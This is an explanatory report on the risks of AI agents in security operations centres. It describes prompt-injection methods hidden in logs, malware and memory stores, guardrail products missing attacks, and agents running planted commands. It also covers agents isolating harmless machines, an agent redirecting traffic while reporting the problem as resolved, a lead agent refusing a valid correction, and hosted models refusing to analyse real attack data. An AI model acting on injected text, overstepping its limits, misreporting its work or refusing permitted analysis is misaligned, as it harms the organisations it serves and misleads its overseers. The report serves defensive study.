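| Request | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict format | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Concise assessment | 10 | 44 | 34 | 100 |
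| Brief review | 34 | 72 | 96 | 100 |
| Casual request | 0 | 88 | 74 | 98 |

The average across the four models was 3 per cent for the strict request and about 76 per cent for the brief review. Analysts in a hurry are more likely to type something like the brief review, so a tool that passed its tests with a carefully written request could do much worse when they use it.

Nakajima attributes the low rates to the strict output format and fixed objectives. But the strict request also set out the steps of the investigation and listed warning signs. Its sample answer described a suspicious computer, which may have nudged the models towards reporting one. Nakajima's slides give no results for clean computers, so they don't show whether the strict request would raise more false alarms. In Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, limiting the output still left 38 per cent of summaries open to fake structure.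 A fixed format alone therefore seems to protect less than Nakajima's figures suggest.

In another demonstration, planted text made the agent report a legitimate browser-update task as malicious and make up reasons. An analyst who believed the report would waste time on the wrong program. Nakajima recommends reducing the agent's permissions, which can stop injected text from leading to dangerous commands. But even an agent that can only read and report can still be misled into leaving out evidence or pointing to a false lead.

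### Higher success rates and layered defences

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, found that log injection succeeded far more often than in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment. They tested three commercial-grade models, which they call "production LLMs", on a benchmark of 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them adversarial. The attacks aimed to hide activity, create false positives, extract information or take over the model's output. On average, 83.4 per cent succeeded, and the highest rate was 88.2 per cent.

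Differences in the models, the injected text and the definition of success can easily produce a gap this large. Pandey and Bhujang's average of 26.6 per cent also includes two classes of text that rarely worked. A SOC can't use either average to predict how its own tool will perform.

Karanjai and colleagues also tested attacks that spread the misleading text over several log entries. A filter that inspects entries one at a time can miss the text, while a model that reads them together can still reconstruct it. These attacks succeeded 76.4 per cent of the time. The researchers then combined input filtering, stricter instructions and output checks, which cut successful attacks by 90.4 per cent but left a success rate of 8.4 per cent.

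The risk from the remaining 8.4 per cent depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants to give analysts a false lead can send many requests and needs only one to work. Hiding an intrusion is harder because each failed attempt leaves another suspicious record.

### What carries over to newer models

The exact percentages probably do not apply to the best models of late 2026. Pandey and Bhujang's own results show how quickly such figures go out of date. Their simple simulator, built from earlier research on prompt injection, predicted that direct orders would hide 92 per cent of attacks from a model with no defence, but GPT-4o-mini labelled none of them harmless. A tool tested only with direct orders may therefore seem safe when it has resisted only the easiest attack.

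Some newer models resist injected text well. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested whether text in cloud logs could lead agents to run commands, and recorded attack success rates from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. The choice of model can therefore matter a great deal, although a model that resists injected commands may still write an inaccurate summary. Nakajima's results also vary widely, even between two Gemini models of the same generation.

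Tests on other models support two of Pandey and Bhujang's findings. False authority and fake structure, at least in combination, still work on the 2025 models that Nakajima tested. Both Nakajima and Karanjai et al. also found that defences reduce the success rate but do not reliably bring it to zero. The evidence that summaries are the task most vulnerable to attack comes mainly from GPT-4o-mini, although Nakajima's looser requests, which invited freer answers, were also much riskier than the strict one.

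### Does the text reach the model?

Logging software may cut misleading text short, split it between fields or change its format before it reaches the model. Pandey and Bhujang added their text to synthetic logs and acknowledge that real logging systems might weaken the attack or help it.

In *Poisoning the SOC*, presented at the DEF CON 34 security conference, Seymour, of Salesforce, examines this route in a real enterprise system. Seymour catalogued which attacker-written fields survive entry into a working SIEM, then tested whether text in each one reaches the company's agents and changes their conclusions. The possible effects listed include suppressed detections, decoy investigations and analyses that never reach a conclusion. The abstract gives no success rates, so the study is better evidence that this route matters in practice than of how often an attack would succeed.

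A false assumption about a log field can let attackers mislead a model. For LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, published in September 2025, Tom Neaves, a consultant at the security company, asked models to summarise three log entries that contained planted text. The entries came from a web server, a remote login service and an organisation's internal Windows network. Every summary gave a false source address. The Windows summary also named the wrong computer, a payroll workstation, which could send analysts to a machine that had nothing to do with the attack.

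Neaves at first withheld details of the Windows case while contacting the vendor, which LevelBlue's *Scenario 3* identified as Microsoft in January 2026. Neaves had expected the username field to be too short for an instruction, because the documentation gave a limit of 20 characters. But when a login failed, Windows recorded much longer text in the username and domain fields, and an attacker can create a failed login record without a valid password.

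Microsoft's security response team said the issue did not meet the threshold for immediate servicing under its public "bug bar", the criteria it uses to rank security flaws. This decision is defensible because a log that cut off long usernames would lose evidence, and the model, not the log, altered the address in the summary. LevelBlue does not name that model, so the demonstration does not show that Microsoft's own security assistant makes this mistake. Neaves also published only one response for each case, which shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works. Even so, a SOC can't assume that a field is safe just because its documented length is short.

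### What attackers have tried

Most of the real cases involve malicious files. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) reports that Cisco's Talos security team found text aimed at AI analysis in 84 malware samples from four families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Its script opens with a comment (a note that has no effect when the program runs) claiming that the code is harmless. Talos later found an identical comment in nine other scripts from at least four actors.

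In Talos's tests, the best techniques changed the result in the attacker's favour in about 35 per cent of runs. An early malware prototype was less successful. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes it as apparently experimental and reports that its injected text failed against some models.

Other attackers try to stop the analysis. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a program that steals data from Mac computers, and the company links the program to North Korea with high confidence. It contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as expired sessions and full disks, apparently to make an AI agent give up. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) reports a script that a Russia-aligned group used in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script included a decoy request for help with a nuclear weapon, intended to make a model refuse before it reached the malicious code.

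SentinelLABS and ESET document what the attackers attempted, but neither reports that the text deceived a defender's tool. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda also found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants.

The number of malware samples is a poor guide to the number of attacks. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 samples with some connection to AI, and only 12 had appeared on computers protected by Palo Alto Networks' endpoint software. Many of the rest were research code or security tests. Unit 42's endpoint records end in June 2025, before several of the cases above, and it did not specifically study text aimed at AI analysts. But public malware collections may exaggerate how common that technique is too.

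Text aimed at a model can also help defenders detect the attacker. Fetterman notes that the text has to be readable, so ordinary software can search for it. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) adds that fixed detection rules and tools that watch a program's behaviour still work on such files. The risk is greatest for a SOC that lets a model decide first and examines a file further only if the model flags it.

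Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) tested whether misleading comments in code help or harm the attacker. In March 2026, the company found scripts on its platform with thousands of lines written to convince AI systems that the code was safe. Its researchers then added similar comments to 100 scripts they knew to be malicious or abusive and tested them on seven models in 18,400 calls. A moderate number of comments cut one cheaper model's detection rate from 90 to 67 per cent. A very large number made several models more likely to treat the code as suspicious.

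Across the seven models, average detection was 67.3 per cent without added comments. It fell to 53.3 per cent when the comments were a tiny part of the file and rose to 99 per cent when they were a large part. File size probably explains some of this difference. The same comments make up a smaller share of a larger file, and the models found only 12 to 18 per cent of the malicious scripts among the largest files, with or without the comments. They found nearly all of those among the smallest files. An attacker might therefore gain more by hiding malicious code in a large amount of harmless code than by adding comments to mislead the model.

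Cloudflare recommends removing comments before a model reads the code, which loses little because comments do not affect what a program does. Logs are harder to clean this way because a strange username may be both an instruction to the model and the only record of what the intruder tried.

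## What can go wrong when the model is allowed to act?

A model that can isolate computers, disable accounts or run repair commands can cause an outage by acting on a wrong conclusion, and an attacker may try to make it do so. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) found that in simulated intrusions, models that had correctly identified the real threat often acted against harmless targets as well. GPT-5.2 did so in 33 of 40 episodes and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 18 of 40. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a case of a language model's own security response causing an outage. However, automated responses that don't use a language model have locked out legitimate users, and people make similar mistakes by hand.

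### What a wrong action costs

If a model wrongly reports the Manchester clerk's login as an intrusion, an analyst loses a few minutes, but if it can also disable her account, the payroll waits until somebody restores it. Addington gives the more serious example of isolating a domain controller, the server that checks logins on an organisation's Windows network. Staff might then be unable to log in to anything, and the security team could lose some of the systems it needs for its investigation.

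Waiting is also risky. Eddy (2026) reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has issued guidance calling for faster containment of attacks that use AI agents.

A simple calculation shows how the right choice depends on the target. Let p be the probability that a machine is compromised, L the loss if an intrusion continues, and C the cost of isolating a harmless machine. If isolation always stops the intrusion, it is worthwhile on average when

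p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

Suppose the intrusion would cost £1 million. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs £1,000, the team should isolate it whenever the probability that it is compromised exceeds 0.1 per cent. If wrongly isolating a domain controller costs £500,000, that probability has to exceed 33 per cent. A model therefore needs information about what a machine does for the organisation as well as how suspicious it looks.

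### Four models in a simulated intrusion

Barnes's January 2026 test simulates a common kind of attack. An intruder sends a phishing email, uses a stolen password, moves to another machine, reaches the data and tries to send it out. A language model plays the intruder, but a fixed program limits it to valid moves. The attack advances while the defending model investigates, unless that model contains it.

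The defender has up to 15 steps, in which it can search logs, open emails and alerts, isolate a computer, block an internet domain, reset a user's account and submit a report. The evidence includes planted text meant to steer the defender towards the wrong action.

The defending model earns one point for each correct detail in its account of the attack and one for each correct containment action. It loses half a point for each detail it leaves unknown and half a point for each wrong containment action, though the total penalty for wrong actions is capped. It also loses two points for acting on planted text and a tenth of a point for every step it takes. A containment action counts only if the model carries it out, even if the model claims in its report to have done so.

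Barnes ran four models on 40 episodes each. "Checked first" is the share of containment actions that the model took after retrieving trusted evidence about the target.

| Model | Episodes with containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Average step of first containment | Checked first | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 4.1 | 37.5% | 3.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 10.6 | 39.2% | 2.37 |
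| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 8.6 | 42.9% | 2.61 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 9.0 | 54.2% | 3.45 |

Every model identified the real threat when it acted. Barnes concludes that the models could detect the attack well enough but lacked restraint. GPT-5.2's speed had one advantage that the scoring does not directly reward. In the example Barnes gives, GPT-5.2 started containment before the intruder had moved to a second machine.

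### How to read the false positive rate

Barnes reports a false positive rate of 82.5 per cent for GPT-5.2, meaning that the model took at least one wrong containment action in 82.5 per cent of episodes. All four models took between 0.42 and 0.44 wrong actions for every correct one, so only about 30 per cent of their actions were wrong. The episode figure still matters because isolating one essential server can stop a business.

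Claude's lower rate of wrong containments is only partly reassuring, because most of its advantage over GPT-5.2 came from acting less often. Barnes calls Claude "partially calibrated" because it waited longer and made wrong containments in fewer episodes, but it took no containment action in 15 of the 40 attacks. When it did act, it hit a harmless target in 18 of 25 episodes, or 72 per cent. The equivalent figures are 70 per cent for DeepSeek, 77 per cent for Gemini and 82.5 per cent for GPT-5.2.

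OpenSec does not penalize missed containment, so the total score is a poor guide to which model would be safest to use. DeepSeek scored highest despite taking wrong actions in 26 episodes, while Claude made the fewest such errors and scored lowest. Barnes warns against using the score alone to decide whether to deploy a model.

Planted text probably explains only a minority of the wrong actions. Barnes recorded a violation when a model's action used a detail, such as a domain name, that appeared only in the planted text. Text that fitted the incident succeeded in 15 to 25 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 0 to 7 per cent for obvious orders and 0 to 10 per cent for more complex text. GPT-5.2 acted wrongly much more often than planted text succeeded. It also took most of its containment actions without first checking trusted evidence about the target, which suggests haste.

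With 40 episodes per model, the margin of error is about 12 to 15 percentage points. The gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude is unlikely to be due to chance, but the order of the other models is uncertain. The paper gives the number of standard scenarios as 20 in one place and 40 in another, so some episodes may repeat a scenario. Barnes did not test human analysts for comparison. Every episode contained an attack, so the results don't show how often a model would isolate something after a false alarm, and most alerts in a real queue are false alarms.

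Newer models have replaced the ones Barnes tested and may show more restraint. But Barnes noticed during development that models were more willing to take containment actions when the evidence had realistic details about its source and reliability. Tests with crude evidence may therefore make a model look more cautious than it would be in a SOC.

Barnes also tried to train a small model, Qwen3 4B, to act with more restraint, using the parts of the OpenSec score as rewards. The trained model still took a wrong action in 70 per cent of episodes and a correct one in only 47.5 per cent. Barnes treats this as a preliminary experiment and suggests showing the model good examples before rewarding it for its own attempts.

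### An objection that changed nothing

A second agent may notice a wrong action and still fail to correct it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a test in which agents shared the work of a SOC. The lead agent isolated one VPN gateway, but the evidence showed that the intruder was on another.

The analyst agent found that the wrong gateway had been isolated. It explained that the activity there was a routine certificate renewal and asked the lead to isolate the other gateway. The lead replied that it could not authorise a change of target and told the analyst to record the conflict. The analyst's final report correctly described the other gateway as compromised, but still listed the wrong one as the contained machine.

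In a real company, this mistake would have cut off staff who used the harmless gateway while the intruder kept access through the other. The case shows that a correct objection is of little use if no agent in the team has both the authority and the willingness to act on it, though we can't tell from one case how often agent teams fail this way.

### Commands taken from logs

An agent that can run repair commands can do a wider range of damage than one that can only isolate machines or disable accounts. Shah tested this risk in LogJack with agents that investigate faults in cloud systems. Like SOC agents, they read logs that outsiders can influence and then act on what they read. Shah works at Amazon but did the study independently.

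The test used 32 records with planted instructions and 10 harmless ones. Shah gave each record to eight models five times under each of three sets of standing instructions. The first set allowed the agent to investigate and fix problems, the second told it to report its findings without fixing anything, and the third told it to carry out any fix it identified. Each model therefore went through 160 attack trials per set. The test software intercepted every command before it ran and ended most trials at the first dangerous one.

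The table gives percentages of trials. All columns except the third use the instructions that allowed fixes.

| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran the planted command when told not to fix anything | Ran a dangerous command on harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2 | 99.4 | 30.0 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 | 88.1 | 1.9 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5 | 62.5 | 0 | 2 |
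| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1 | 41.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6 | 57.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9 | 42.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 0.6 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 19.4 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command word for word, but it attempted other dangerous commands in 31 of the 160 trials. It attempted none on the harmless records, so the planted text probably influenced it. The model flagged planted text in 115 of the trials, but recognising an attack evidently doesn't guarantee a safe response. In one case, Gemini identified a planted command as suspicious, removed the obviously malicious part and ran the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

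Some models attempted dangerous commands even without an attacker. Llama did so in 44 per cent of trials on harmless records. Claude Opus did so in 18 per cent, about as often as on records with planted instructions. Some of the harmless records described problems that engineers had already fixed, which tested whether a model would repeat the repair.

Six of the planted instructions were meant to make the agent run an outsider's code, which could give an attacker control of the machine. Six of the eight models tried to run such code at least once when they were allowed to fix problems. Llama and Gemini each tried in 29 of 30 trials, and neither Claude model did.

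Telling the models not to fix anything helped a great deal. Every model except Llama then followed the planted commands less than 2 per cent of the time, and no model attempted a dangerous command on a harmless record. But the instruction also prevents useful repairs, and Llama disobeyed it in nearly a third of the attack trials. Removing the tools that change systems gives firmer protection, because a model can't run a command without a tool that accepts it.

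Guardrail products, which scan text for planted instructions, missed almost all of the attacks. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield flagged 1 of the 32 attack records, and Google's Model Armor flagged none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI flagged one attack record and one harmless record. Amazon's guardrail did not inspect the results of an agent's searches, so Shah gave it no score. The products did detect the same instructions when they were not formatted as logs, which suggests that buyers should test them on realistic logs. When Shah reported the weakness in Model Armor, Google replied that its reward programme for security flaws does not cover guardrail bypasses.

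The percentages date from April 2026. They may be too high for a tool with narrower permissions, since Shah's agents could submit any command. Shah wrote all the attacks by hand and identified dangerous commands with an unvalidated list of text patterns, which could have missed harmful commands or counted reasonable ones as dangerous.

### Turning the defence on its owner

An attacker without the access to switch off a company's network may be able to get the company's security agent to do it. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* describes this as a confused-deputy problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing its legitimate privileges.

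In 2026, Nguyen tested a working security system in which a model read logs and changed the firewall without human approval. According to the study's abstract, the system took a harmful privileged action in three of eight attack scenarios. In one, it blocked the gateway connecting the network to the outside. The attacker needed only the ability to cause activity on a monitored machine, not access to the SOC.

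Nguyen then added a rule that every detail of a privileged action, such as the address to block, must come from a trusted field in the records and never from the model's free-text reasoning. With the full defence, none of the eight attacks succeeded. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a defence that failed 31 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing eight independent tests. The study also covers only one model and one installation. The rule might not have stopped the lead agent from isolating the wrong VPN gateway, since both gateways appeared in genuine records.

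Attackers can aim for control as well as disruption. At the DEF CON conference in August 2026, researchers from Tenet Security presented attacks they call Ghostjacking. Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) reports that one attack succeeded in nine of ten attempts against Anthropic's agent Claude Code, in a setup Cloudflare recommends. When an analyst asked the agent to review blocked traffic, it redirected the company's web and email traffic to the attacker, then reported the problem as resolved.

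These were laboratory tests, and PointGuard AI notes that nobody has confirmed such an attack on a live system. Tenet's claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable seems too strong. It appears to rest on how many of them use the affected products (42 per cent for Cloudflare and 48 per cent for the monitoring service Datadog). A company that uses either product is exposed in this way only if it has also connected an agent that can change its systems.

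A model can do similar harm without any attacker if it invents a detail. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) warns that a made-up value in a command can cause an outage. If a model correctly decides to block an intruder but supplies the wrong address, it may block a customer or the company's own server. The paper's system lets the model choose only from a fixed list of actions, and ordinary software checks each value before a command runs.

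### Outages that have already happened

In April 2025, an error at Microsoft locked people out of their accounts at a number of organisations. Microsoft had discovered that it was storing some users' login tokens, the temporary credentials that keep a person signed in, and it cancelled them as a precaution. This inadvertently generated alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked, according to a Microsoft support statement quoted in Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025). Automated controls then blocked accounts in response. The article describes one user who had to reset a password to get back in.

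Neither that account nor TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* mentions a language model or gives the total number of people affected. The blocks apparently worked as designed but relied on false alerts. A model might have prevented some of them by checking for other signs of theft, but it would have made the same mistake if it had accepted the alerts as true.

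A larger outage followed an automated action by Google Cloud on 19 May 2026. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) explains that the action wrongly suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software. Railway's services on Google Cloud stopped at once. Those on its own machines and on Amazon's cloud kept running, but customers soon lost access to them because the system that directed traffic to them depended on Google.

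Google restored access to the account within 20 minutes of the first failures, but the outage lasted about eight hours. The disks did not all come back for another hour and a half, the network took until about 1.30 a.m., and Railway then had to restart its own services in stages. The effects of an action may therefore continue long after it is reversed. It is unclear whether the suspension was a security response, because InfoQ (2026) reports that Google had not publicly explained it. Railway's report does not mention a language model.

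People can cause the same kind of damage. In February 2025, a Cloudflare employee responding to a report of a phishing site disabled the company's whole R2 storage service instead of the site. Cloudflare (2025) says R2 was unavailable for 59 minutes. The admin software did not identify the account as Cloudflare's own, so it allowed the action. When engineers tried to reverse it, they found that the tool they needed depended on R2. The outage also delayed customers' logs and destroyed up to 13.6 per cent of those due for storage in R2, so a security team investigating an intrusion that morning could have lost some of its evidence.

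The lack of published reports of outages caused by a language model is only modest evidence that these tools are safe. Most of the teams in Kohgadai's survey that let AI act alone restrict it to low-risk actions, and organizations would rarely publicly report a wrongly disabled account or a wrongly isolated laptop.

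## What new access and data does the tool expose?

Intruders can break into the AI tool used to investigate incidents. It holds logins for other security products, reads records from across the organisation and often sends some of those records to an outside company. In 2026, Splunk, which makes a widely used SIEM, fixed flaws in its AI add-ons that could reveal login tokens, show restricted data to unauthorised users or let an administrator run commands on the underlying server. In October, thieves who took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance used the company's internal AI tools as part of the theft, although nobody has reported that these were security tools.

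An attacker can misuse such a tool by planting text in the logs, but also by logging in with a stolen password and asking it questions.

### Accounts and keys

To investigate the Manchester clerk's login, a tool has to read the email provider's records and search the SIEM. To disable her account, it also needs permission to change the company's user directory. Tools usually get this access with tokens or keys, which are strings of characters that software presents in place of a password. An intruder who copies a token can often use it from another machine without going through the model, so telling the model to be careful doesn't prevent this.

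Splunk's MCP Server app lets outside AI agents work with data in Splunk through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. In April 2026, Splunk (2026) disclosed that versions of the app before 1.0.3 exposed users' session and authorisation tokens in Splunk's internal logs in readable form, and rated the flaw's severity 7.2 out of 10. By default only administrators can search those logs, which limits the danger, but an intruder with one administrator's account could have collected other people's tokens and acted in their names.

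Version 1.0.3 of the app keeps tokens out of the logs. The security company SentinelOne also advises customers to replace any tokens the logs may have exposed and to remove the app's administrative permission from anyone who doesn't need it. Upgrading the app doesn't cancel tokens already in old logs, which work until they expire or somebody cancels them.

A more serious flaw affected the Splunk AI Toolkit, an add-on for using AI models with Splunk data. In June, Splunk reported that a Splunk administrator could run commands on the server hosting the software, and rated the flaw 9.1. Splunk administrators may have no login for that server, so an intruder with a stolen administrator account could have used the flaw to gain access to it and perhaps alter the evidence stored there. Version 5.7.4 fixed the flaw.

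The usual precautions for powerful accounts apply to the tool. It should have its own account, so that its actions are easy to tell from an employee's, and its tokens should expire quickly. A SOC can also give it separate accounts for reading logs and for containment. An intruder who steals the log-reading account can still read a great deal but can't disable anyone's account.

### Connections to other products

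A tool connected to many products can give its users access they don't otherwise have. If a junior analyst can't open payroll records but the assistant can, the analyst may be able to get them by asking the assistant. An intruder using the analyst's account could do the same. Palo Alto's rule that an agent can't exceed the permissions of the person using it prevents this, as long as the permissions work.

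Splunk customers can restrict a role so that its members' searches leave out certain records. In May 2026, Splunk disclosed that versions of its AI Toolkit before 5.7.3 contained a setting that could override these restrictions and let low-privileged users read confidential data. The setting came with the app, so data could be exposed without any model error. After installing an AI add-on, a SOC should therefore log in with a restricted account and check that off-limits records are still hidden.

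The products that the tool connects to also have flaws. Arghire (2026) reports in *Splunk Patches Nearly 140 Flaws Across Three Core Products* that Splunk's November updates covered its main platform, its Enterprise Security product and its SOAR software. Some of the flaws could let an attacker bypass the login or run code remotely. An intruder who controls the SOAR platform can start a containment playbook directly, without deceiving a model.

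These disclosures show that much of the risk comes from ordinary software faults. A SOC can reduce this risk by installing updates promptly and keeping the management pages of its security products off the public internet. The disclosures don't show that Splunk is less secure than its competitors, because a company that looks hard for flaws and publishes them will have a longer list than one that doesn't.

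### What the model provider receives

Incident records are unusually sensitive. The file on the clerk's case might contain her emails, her location and the invoices the intruder opened. Logs sometimes contain passwords, such as when someone types one into the username box by mistake. The team's notes may include a lawyer's advice on whether the company has to tell its customers. An intruder who could read the file during the investigation would learn which stolen accounts the team had found and which it had missed.

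If the model runs on a provider's servers, each request sends part of this material there. Large providers generally promise not to train models on business customers' data without the customer's agreement. OpenAI has promised this since March 2023 for its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. In 2025, it normally kept API requests and answers for up to 30 days to detect abuse, but approved customers could arrange for it to keep none.

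A provider that promises not to train on data can still store it, and stored data can leak or become evidence. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied to API customers unless they had a zero-retention arrangement, and OpenAI had to keep preserving new data until September. A SOC that relied on deletion after 30 days could therefore have had its data kept longer without its consent.

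The company that sells the security tool may also keep a copy of the conversation, so a customer needs to know what both companies store, for how long, and which of their employees can read it.

The tool creates new records, such as incident summaries, analysts' questions and the model's early guesses about who was to blame, that an opponent in a lawsuit might ask to see. Legal privilege, which lets a party withhold certain communications with lawyers and material prepared for lawsuits, may not protect these records. Even reports written without AI can fall outside it. In 2020, a US court ordered Capital One to give people suing it a report that the security company Mandiant had written about the bank's 2019 data breach. Capital One's lawyers had arranged for the report, but the court found that the bank would have wanted a similar one for business reasons anyway. A summary that a model writes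 automatically after every incident looks even more like a routine business record. Teams can keep legal advice in a separate system that the model can't search.

Ordinary software can remove passwords and replace names before a request leaves the organisation. It should use the same replacement for a name each time, so the model can still tell that two events involve one account. Some evidence will still be lost, because a misspelled name or an odd email address may reveal the attacker.

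Running a model on the organisation's own machines avoids sending the records to a model provider, but the organisation then has to secure and maintain the server itself. A local model need not give worse results. In tests by Tsegai and colleagues, one model small enough for a single powerful workstation did as well as GPT-4.1, though other open models did much worse.

Data can also leave through the tool's other connections. In June 2026, Splunk disclosed that AI Toolkit versions before 5.7.4 did not limit the AI agent's outbound requests to approved internet domains. A low-privileged user could make the toolkit contact an attacker's server and possibly send data to it. Splunk rated this flaw only 4.3, but the score doesn't reflect what a particular customer keeps in its logs. Besides updating the toolkit, a SOC can set its firewall to allow only the few outside addresses the tool needs,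 which works even if the tool's own settings are wrong.

### Memory and reference documents

Some agents keep notes from one investigation to the next. After the clerk's case, an agent might record that she often travels to Singapore. Many tools also search a collection of reference documents, such as past incident reports and a list of the most important servers. An intruder who can read this material learns about the network and the team's habits, and one who can change it may influence every later investigation that uses it. For example, a false note about Singapore could lead the agent to close the next alert about the clerk's account.

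*Logic-Layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* (Huang, Atta and Mehmood, 2026), an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes attacks in which the attacker plants an instruction in an agent's memory or document store, where it stays until a later event triggers it, possibly in another session. Misleading text in a log normally affects only the investigations that use that log, but a stored instruction can remain after the case closes, and the analyst who sees its effects may never have seen the original text.

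The article proposes letting only certain roles write to memory and having the tool check entries when it retrieves them. It also proposes hash chaining, in which each entry includes a digital fingerprint calculated partly from the entry before it. The fingerprints would no longer match if somebody edited the Singapore note after the agent saved it. Hash chaining would not help if an intruder's log entry had misled the agent into writing a false note. To guard against that, each note needs a recorded source and an expiry date, and the agent should have to confirm the note with fresh evidence before closing an alert.

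Huang and colleagues say that tests on several major language models confirmed the risk, but their article gives no success rates and names no affected security product. It makes a plausible case for protecting memory but doesn't show how often such attacks would work against a SOC.

### Components from other suppliers

A single tool may combine one company's model with another's search software, several connectors and dozens of free code libraries. A fault in any of these can expose the whole tool. In August 2026, Splunk issued fixes for five add-ons at once, including the AI Toolkit, the MCP Server app, a feed of threat intelligence from Cisco Talos and a connector for moving data into Splunk. The most serious flaw had a severity score of 9.1. A customer that used all five add-ons had to update each one, which is difficult for a team that doesn't know which add-ons it has installed.

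An attacker can also compromise the supplier. In August 2025, intruders used tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat product for sales teams, to copy records from the Salesforce accounts that hundreds of companies had connected to it. Cloudflare, one of the victims, searched its stolen support records and found 104 of its own access tokens, which it replaced. SOC tools rely on similar tokens, and incident files, like those support records, can contain credentials that people have pasted in. A customer can't prevent a break-in at its supplier, but it can limit what the supplier's token can read and make sure somebody knows how to cancel it quickly.

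### The Binance theft

According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), the theft began in June, when an engineer looking for an AI coding product downloaded a tampered installer. Binance noticed unusual activity, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's colleagues.

In September, someone posing as a project director contacted another engineer on a recruitment site. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the interviews included a video call with a supposed chief executive. The engineer then downloaded a coding test to a work computer. The test contained malicious code that Binance's endpoint defences failed to detect.

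Binance says that on 20 October the attackers used the engineer's computer and internal AI tools to reach the computers of two other engineers, who worked on its wallets, the systems that hold customers' cryptocurrency. On one of those computers, they found a token that let them deploy software on the company's servers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers, and emptied the first five wallets of one currency within about four minutes. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied it.

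Constantin opens by saying that the attackers used the AI tool to take control of the wallets, but according to the timeline in the same article, the tool only helped them reach two computers, and the theft itself relied on stolen credentials. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published on 30 October, had already pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop and access to one of its services.

Binance has not publicly explained what the AI tool was for, what permissions it had, or whether the attackers deceived a model or used the tool through the engineer's account. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, in *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı*, reports that the company is withholding some technical details so that other attackers can't use them. Binance calls the findings preliminary and plans an independent review.

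Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element in the hack was the victim's own AI, and that the attackers didn't need any AI of their own. The rest of the attack used familiar methods, including a fake recruiter, a malicious file and an overly broad deployment permission. Segal calls it the first large incident whose public record raises the question of what attackers can do with a company's AI tools.

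That seems a fair reading, but it doesn't show how much the tool mattered. The attackers already controlled a computer inside the company and might have reached the other two without AI. The deployment token probably mattered more. If it had worked only on test servers, or had expired after an hour, the attackers might not have reached the wallets even after taking over the engineers' computers.

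A similar break-in could be worse with a SOC agent, which may be able to search every department's logs and isolate any laptop. The Binance case doesn't show that anyone has used a SOC agent this way, but it gives security teams a reason to check what an intruder could do with theirs from one analyst's computer, and to require a fresh login for sensitive actions.

Binance says it has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and the affected wallet system. A SOC whose agent had helped an intruder would also have to rebuild the agent, and until then would have to investigate the intrusion without it.

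## Will the model help when it is needed?

A hosted model may refuse to analyse evidence of an attack, and its provider can withdraw it without notice. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, tried to analyse a break-in with leading commercial models. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. The team instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download), on its own servers.

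Providers train models to refuse requests that could help an attacker. Some also use classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request and can block it. But an analyst who asks how a piece of malware works may use the same words as someone who wants to build one.

### Refusals at a student competition

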